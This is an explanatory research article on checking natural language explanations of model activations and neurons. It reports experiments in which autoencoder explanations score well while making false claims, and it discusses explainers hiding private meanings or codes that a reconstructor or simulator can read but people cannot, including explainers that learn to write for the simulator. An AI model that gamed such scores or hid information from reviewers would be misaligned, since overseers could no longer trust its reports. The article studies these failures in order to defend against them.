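Researchers can also test what the score allows by starting an NLA on bad summaries and seeing whether later training corrects them. A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, did this in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's published code. Claude wrote the summaries for the initial training, as usual, but the team altered the content.

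In the first experiment, the team added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The Roman senator Cato the Elder famously ended his speeches this way, and the sentence has no known connection to Qwen. After the initial training, the verbalizer added it to every explanation. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, or about an eighth of the run, probably because explanations were limited to 150 tokens and a fixed sentence gives no information about a particular activation. The verbalizer got a higher reward by using the space for something that varied.

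The second experiment made the remarks harder to remove by having Claude work a love of Carthage into each summary. For example, a list in the text might continue "like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of the explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, only 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for Carthage.

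So the reconstruction score removes some of the biases that Claude's summaries introduce. If the verbalizer keeps mentioning an idea after long training, the idea probably isn't just a habit left over from the summaries. But the experiments tested only remarks that were useless for reconstruction. A false remark that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and then training doesn't push the verbalizer to drop it.

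### Starting from false statements

The third experiment tested this possibility. The team asked Claude to identify what mattered in each text and then write nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft had come from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the text ended with a digression about Japanese pottery. But it correctly quoted the text's last word, "wheat", and nearly always got the last word right in other summaries too.

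The team trained one NLA on these false summaries and another on ordinary ones, keeping everything else the same. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in both NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts. The team called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because nobody could check whether it was true of Qwen's internal processing.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
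| Variance explained after initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that had started from false statements finished with a reconstruction score of 0.68, close to the other NLA's 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. An evaluator who saw only these scores would have no reason to suspect that the other NLA's claims were plausible about ten times as often.

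Training also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible, whereas the rate of false claims in Anthropic's NLAs for Claude stayed roughly flat. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the ordinary NLA in this experiment was much less accurate to begin with.

### Why false statements worked

The team suggested two possible causes. The first is that a few true details are enough to reconstruct the activation. The last word of a text reveals a lot about the activation at that point, and the false summaries almost always quoted that word correctly. Earlier work had found that deleting an explanation's final passage, which describes the end of the text, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two passages hardly matters. The team also trained an NLA on only the final passages of ordinary summaries, and this NLA reached 0.67 in a shorter run.

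This is good evidence that the end of the explanation contributes most to the variance explained, but it doesn't prove that the quoted word is enough. The final passage also describes what the text might say next, and the verbalizer could learn to put other information there. The false summaries already quoted the last word during the initial training, yet the NLA's variance explained was only 0.33 afterward, and reinforcement learning doubled it. The two models may have learned to use the quoted word better, or to use information elsewhere in the explanation.

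The second possible cause is that the false claims themselves carried information. Claude's nonsense was related to the text, so texts on similar subjects may have led to similar falsehoods. If Claude tends to mention Portuguese fishing villages when it writes nonsense about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to treat the villages as a sign of those crafts. The team compared this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on numbers generated by another model can pick up that model's preference for a particular animal.

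The team had less direct evidence for this cause, but Dingeto's invented stories show that an NLA can come to depend on false words. In a milder version, false claims may carry some of their information openly, through a correct theme. For example, when given a text about exercise machines, the NLA that had started from false statements described a book about exercise programmes. There was no book, but a person would also learn from the description that the text was about exercise.

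Both causes probably contribute, and simple edits could help separate them. If deleting the quoted last word ruined the reconstruction, that would support the first cause. If replacing each false claim with a different false claim on the same theme lowered the score, the reconstructor must have relied on the specific claims.

The experiment was also limited to one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, and it used 20,000 documents where Anthropic's set-up had used 100,000. Even the team's ordinary NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Opus NLA's explanations, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible. Larger NLAs may depend less on false claims. But the Opus NLA explained less of the variance (0.61) despite being more accurate, so you can't tell from a score of this size how truthful an NLA is.

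### What rewriting can miss

These experiments suggest that rewriting can expose a code in the wording of an explanation but may miss a private meaning, though none of the studies tested this directly. For example, the reconstructor might take "market" to mean a forest. A paraphrase may say "marketplace" and a French translation "marché", but both preserve the false statement. A reconstructor that responds to meaning will probably still produce the activation for a forest, so the score will hardly change, just as it would if the explanation were true.

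Rewriting may still expose some private meanings, because a convention that depends on the exact word "market" could fail when a synonym replaces it. But a more faithful paraphrase also preserves more of any signal that lies in the content. Roger and Greenblatt describe a similar weakness, in which a writer hides information in its choice of example and a paraphraser may be able to reword the example but not replace it with another.

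The small losses in Anthropic's test are therefore good evidence against codes that use word choice or the order of passages. They are much weaker evidence that the reconstructor interprets the words as a person would.

Replacing the reconstructor can expose private meanings. Dingeto trained a new one that had never seen the verbalizer's explanations. In the parts of the template with private meanings, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the new one. The new reconstructor still depended on true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at the task. The result was almost the same when the new reconstructor had learned from descriptions with different phrasing.

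This test was possible because Dingeto knew what was true in every story and could train the new reconstructor on correct descriptions. For a real model, the available descriptions are usually Claude's guesses. If two reconstructors learn from the same false summaries, both may learn to read "Portuguese fishing villages" as Latin American crafts, and swapping one for the other won't reveal the problem. An evaluator should therefore also change claims one at a time to find which ones affect the score, and check whether those are true where the text can settle it. A more general remedy would be a simulator trained to imitate human readers, who would read a word like "market" literally.

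## Training the simulator to read explanations as people do

A human-imitating simulator reads an explanation and a text and predicts the neuron activations that a person would predict, including the person's mistakes. A program then compares these predictions with the neuron's true activations, as in OpenAI's method. An explanation scores well only if its ordinary meaning would lead a reader to the right predictions, so a message in the explanation that people can't read shouldn't raise the score.

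### Two training targets

Suppose a neuron fires on "forest", but the explainer has come to describe such neurons as firing on "words for markets". In the test sentence "They left the market and walked back through the forest", the true activation is 10 on the last word and 0 on the other nine.

A simulator that trains on true activations may have met this mismatch many times. Its loss falls if it learns that "market" means forest, so it predicts 10 on "forest", and the false explanation gets a perfect correlation of 1. A person would predict 10 on "market" and 0 elsewhere. A simulator that imitates people would do the same, and the explanation would score

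correlation = −10 / 90 ≈ −0.11

Training a simulator on true activations makes it better at predicting them. Choi and colleagues at Transluce trained theirs to output each true activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. Accurate descriptions take a lot of work to write by hand, so they worked in two stages. They trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidate descriptions, used it to rank the candidates for a new set of neurons, and trained a second simulator on the highest-ranked ones. If the first simulator had learned to read some descriptions differently from how people do, its rankings could have passed that reading on to the second.

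The results offer weak evidence of such an effect. The automatic descriptions beat the human expert's on 75 of 100 neurons with the trained simulator, but on only 65 with an untrained one. A private meaning could cause this difference, but so could chance or the untrained simulator's lower accuracy.

### Where the proposal comes from

It isn't clear who first proposed training the simulator on human predictions. In May 2024, Oikarinen and Weng argued in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a simulator should be "human aligned" and predict activations as a person would. They also wanted the explainer and the simulator to be different models, since one model in both roles could use a code that people can't interpret or misunderstand a concept the same way twice. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues wrote that training a simulator to imitate people would require the activations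 that a person would have produced from a description, but they left this to future work. The idea may be older, as OpenAI was already concerned about hidden messages in 2023.

By October 2026 nobody seemed to have published a simulator trained on people's predictions of activations, although a small or recent project could easily have escaped notice.

Oikarinen and Weng took a different route for image models. They explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, and one of their explanations begins

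2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled

SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, estimates the probability that a picture shows each concept. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, these three terms contribute about 3.2 to the predicted activation. To bring the probabilities closer to human judgement, the researchers adjusted two numbers until SigLIP's estimates fitted the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures.

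This procedure differs from the human-imitation proposal because nobody reads an explanation and guesses when the neuron will fire. But with only two adjustable numbers, the simulator has almost no room to learn a code. The weighted sum also makes the human part easy, because people are better at judging whether a picture shows a sled than at guessing an activation. One weakness is that some of the explanations came from another SigLIP model, which may share the simulator's misunderstandings.

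### Collecting and using human predictions

For a language model, the procedure would have four steps:

1. People read an explanation and a text, without the true activations, and mark from 0 to 10 how strongly they expect the neuron to fire on each word.
2. The evaluator trains the simulator to minimise its squared distance from these marks.
3. The evaluator tests the simulator on new readers and on kinds of explanation that it didn't train on.
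4. Only after the simulator has passed does a program compare its predictions with the true activations.

The loss in the second step is

loss = average of (simulator's prediction − reader's prediction)²

When several people rate the same text, the simulator's loss is lowest if it predicts their average rating. If three readers rate a word 6, 8 and 10, a prediction of 8 gives a loss of (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7, and any other prediction gives a higher loss.

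Because readers differ, even a perfect simulator won't match a new reader exactly. If readers' errors are independent and have variance σ², the average squared difference is 2σ² between two readers and σ² between a perfect simulator and a new reader. A simulator that matches a new reader as well as another reader does is therefore about as good as one person and could still improve.

Readers shouldn't be told where the neuron actually fired, because they could then learn that "market" means forest, as a simulator can. Testing on new readers also guards against people getting used to the explainer's style. Readers should mark words rather than tokens, because Choi and colleagues note that some of Llama's tokens look like nonsense on their own. A program can then assign the marks to tokens.

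The texts should also include some on which the neuron fires weakly. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Oikarinen and Weng found that the 0.2% of pictures on which a neuron fired most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its effect on the model's performance, and the top 10% for 31%. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. If readers saw only the strongest examples, the simulator would learn little about how people apply an explanation to weaker ones.

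Readers also need a way to say that they can't tell. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies models' explanations of their own answers, defines simulation as what a person infers about the model's output on a new input, and allows for the person being unable to infer anything. Given the explanation "related to pizza", a reader may have no idea whether the neuron fires on "Italy". If readers have to give a number, they may write 5, and the simulator will learn to treat a vague explanation as a prediction of moderate firing. With a "can't tell" option, the evaluator can train the simulator to predict how many readers would choose it for each word, and lower the explanation's score when many would.

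The simulator may also ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examined language models that use explanations to predict another model's outputs. The simulators seemed to solve the task themselves most of the time, and the explanations made only a small difference. An existing remedy is to hide the names of the answer categories, but then an explanation can score well just by revealing which category is which. A list of the category names scored higher than the other concept-based explanations, even though it contained no information about the model.

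A simulator could ignore the explanation and guess that the neuron fires on unusual words. To check for this, the evaluator should also collect human predictions made with no explanation and with another neuron's explanation. If swapping the explanation changes people's predictions much more than the simulator's, the simulator isn't using the explanation as people do.

### Adapting the procedure to whole activations

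People can't do the first step for a natural language autoencoder (NLA), because they would have to write down the thousands of numbers in an activation. They could instead read an NLA explanation and choose which of ten texts the activation came from. The evaluator would train a model to imitate their choices, then score the explanation by how often this model picks the right text.

When Dingeto's verbalizer placed Mia at a market instead of in a forest, the reconstructor still rebuilt the activation well. A person reading that explanation would choose a story set in a market, and so would a model that imitates people. The ten texts would need to be similar enough for such details to matter, because if only one were about Mia, a reader could pick it by her name alone. Choosing among texts also tests only what the explanation conveys about the text, so it wouldn't show whether a statement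 such as "the model suspects a test" is true.

### What human checks have found

OpenAI found that people preferred explanations with higher scores, which is some evidence that the scores reflect qualities people value. But people may prefer an explanation because it is clear and plausible, and an explanation with a hidden message can be both. Asking people to predict activations from an explanation tests more directly whether they can use it. Atkinson and Feucht also report that OpenAI's larger simulators did better than smaller ones but had not reached human performance.

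*ALMANACS* (2023) compared GPT-4's predictions with human evaluations, although the explanations it tested were of a language model's behaviour, not of neurons. GPT-4 read these explanations and predicted how the model would answer yes-or-no questions in new scenarios. The overall results were broadly consistent with human evaluation but differed in some cases. The paper recommends using the automated test to supplement human evaluation.

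This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because none of the explanation methods consistently helped GPT-4 predict better than it could without an explanation. When explanations hardly help, a model and a person can reach the same overall result while interpreting the explanations differently. GPT-4 did improve when it received explanations known to be true, so it could use good ones.

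A simulator trained on true activations is still useful for comparison. Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train software agents on correct answers to help researchers plan studies with people. If such an agent can't get the answer from an explanation, people probably can't either. Someone evaluating neuron explanations could likewise use two simulators, one trained on true activations and one on human predictions. If an explanation scores 0.8 with the first and 0.3 with the second, it may contain information that people can't read. The first simulator may also have learned more about how neurons behave, so the evaluator should look for explanations where the gap is unusually large.

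### Training models to explain themselves legibly

A simulator's predictions can also be used to reward clear explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation of itself by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour. It gives the example "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This is a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can work out when the model will refuse too much or too little.

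The result depends on who or what makes the predictions. A user would take "bomb" literally, but a language model trained together with the explainer might learn to treat the word as a code for some other set of prompts, and the score would still rise.

Using a weaker model as the simulator would probably force the explainer to spell out steps that a stronger model could fill in. But it wouldn't rule out private meanings, since even a very weak model can learn to read "market" as "forest". The simulator should therefore stay fixed while the explainer trains, or update only on new human predictions.

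### The cost of human predictions

The first stage of Transluce's simulator training used 4,218 sets of 25 excerpts, or 105,450 excerpts in all. If one person took a minute to read each excerpt with its explanation and mark it, the whole set would take about 1,760 hours. At $25 an hour, that would cost $44,000, about twice the cost of Transluce's whole project. Using three readers per excerpt would triple the labeling cost.

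A simulator trained to imitate people might need far fewer examples, because a language model can already interpret English and has to learn only where its interpretation differs from people's. Transluce's second stage used about 20,000 excerpts, which one person could mark in roughly 330 hours. The evaluator could also reuse the simulator for other subject models, because the simulator learns how people read explanations rather than how one model's neurons behave.

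Paying for more labels isn't enough if the labels are poor. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn that crowdworkers' ratings can be expensive and noisy, and they propose a cheaper procedure. Ratings are still easier to collect than predictions, because a crowdworker can say in seconds whether "sled" describes a picture but needs patience to mark every word of a passage.

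### Human mistakes and unfamiliar concepts

Random mistakes largely average out over many readers, but a simulator will copy mistakes that most readers share. Suppose a neuron fires on all nouns, and the explanation is "nouns". If most readers forget that "Lisbon" is a noun, the simulator will predict that the neuron doesn't fire on it, and a correct explanation will score lower. This penalty is partly deserved, because the explanation misled its readers. The explainer can avoid it by writing "nouns, including names".

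*ELK Proposal* describes a similar weakness in a model that answers questions by imitating the person who labelled its training data. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it holds internally.) The model answers every training question correctly because it reproduces the labels. But in situations that the person wouldn't understand, it gives false answers even though the AI system holds the information needed to answer correctly.

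Copying the mistakes people share is a serious failure when a model's job is to report the truth. It does less harm here, because the model only stands in for a human reader, and its predictions are checked against the neuron's true activations. Shared mistakes will mostly make good explanations score too low. They would raise a false explanation's score only if people misread it in a way that happened to match the neuron.

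Low scores for good explanations still matter, especially in training, where they would teach the explainer to leave out whatever people misunderstand. Bills and colleagues raise the possibility that some neurons represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. No short phrase would let a reader predict when such a neuron activates, so with a simulator that imitates people, a true explanation could score as badly as a meaningless one.

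A longer explanation that defines the concept and gives a few examples and near misses, as a textbook does, may help. Readers could then try to apply it to new texts. This takes more reading time. Readers may also just look for words that resemble the examples, so the test texts should include cases that look like the examples but don't fit the definition.

For a specialised concept, the evaluator can recruit specialists. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) suggests that comparing complex or specialised neuron descriptions may require expert raters. A simulator could learn to imitate both chemists and lay readers, with a label specifying which kind of reader to imitate. If an explanation scored 0.7 with the chemist label and 0.2 with the lay label, that would suggest a concept from chemistry. If both scores are low but a simulator trained on true activations gives a high score, the explanation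 may contain a code or describe something that no current reader understands, and the scores can't distinguish between these two cases.

### Keeping up with the explainer

A simulator can imitate people well on the explanations it trained on and badly on those that an explainer writes later. Suppose that it gives one explanation in 50 a far higher score than people's predictions would. With 25 candidates for each neuron, as in Transluce's system, the chance of at least one such explanation is

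1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

The simulator could be misreading up to 40% of the chosen explanations. Training the explainer on the simulator's scores would make such misreadings more common, and the explainer might also produce new wordings that no reader in the original study saw.

The evaluator therefore needs new human predictions throughout training. People should read some of the explainer's latest explanations, chosen partly at random and partly from those with the highest scores, and make predictions from them. The evaluator then scores each explanation twice, once from their predictions and once from the simulator's. Where the two scores differ, the human predictions can be added to the simulator's training set, but the next check needs explanations the simulator hasn't trained on and readers whose predictions it hasn't trained on.

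For a routine check, two people could each read ten excerpts per explanation for 100 randomly chosen explanations. At a minute per excerpt, this takes about 33 hours in total. If the differences between human and simulator scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average difference has a margin of error of about 0.04. A check of this size would detect widespread drift but could miss a rare flaw, so people should also read the highest-scoring explanations.

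An explanation will usually score somewhat higher with a perfect simulator than with a few human readers, because the simulator predicts the average of many readers, which leaves out their individual mistakes. Suppose an explanation would score 0.80 with the average of a very large group. If one reader's random errors have half the variance of the group's average predictions, that reader's predictions will score about 0.65, and the average of four readers' predictions will score about 0.75. The evaluator should therefore keep the number of readers constant and watch whether the difference grows. If the simulator's scores rise during training while the human scores stay flat, the explainer is probably learning to write explanations that work for the simulator but not for people. The evaluator should then stop using the simulator's scores as a reward until the simulator matches new readers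 again.
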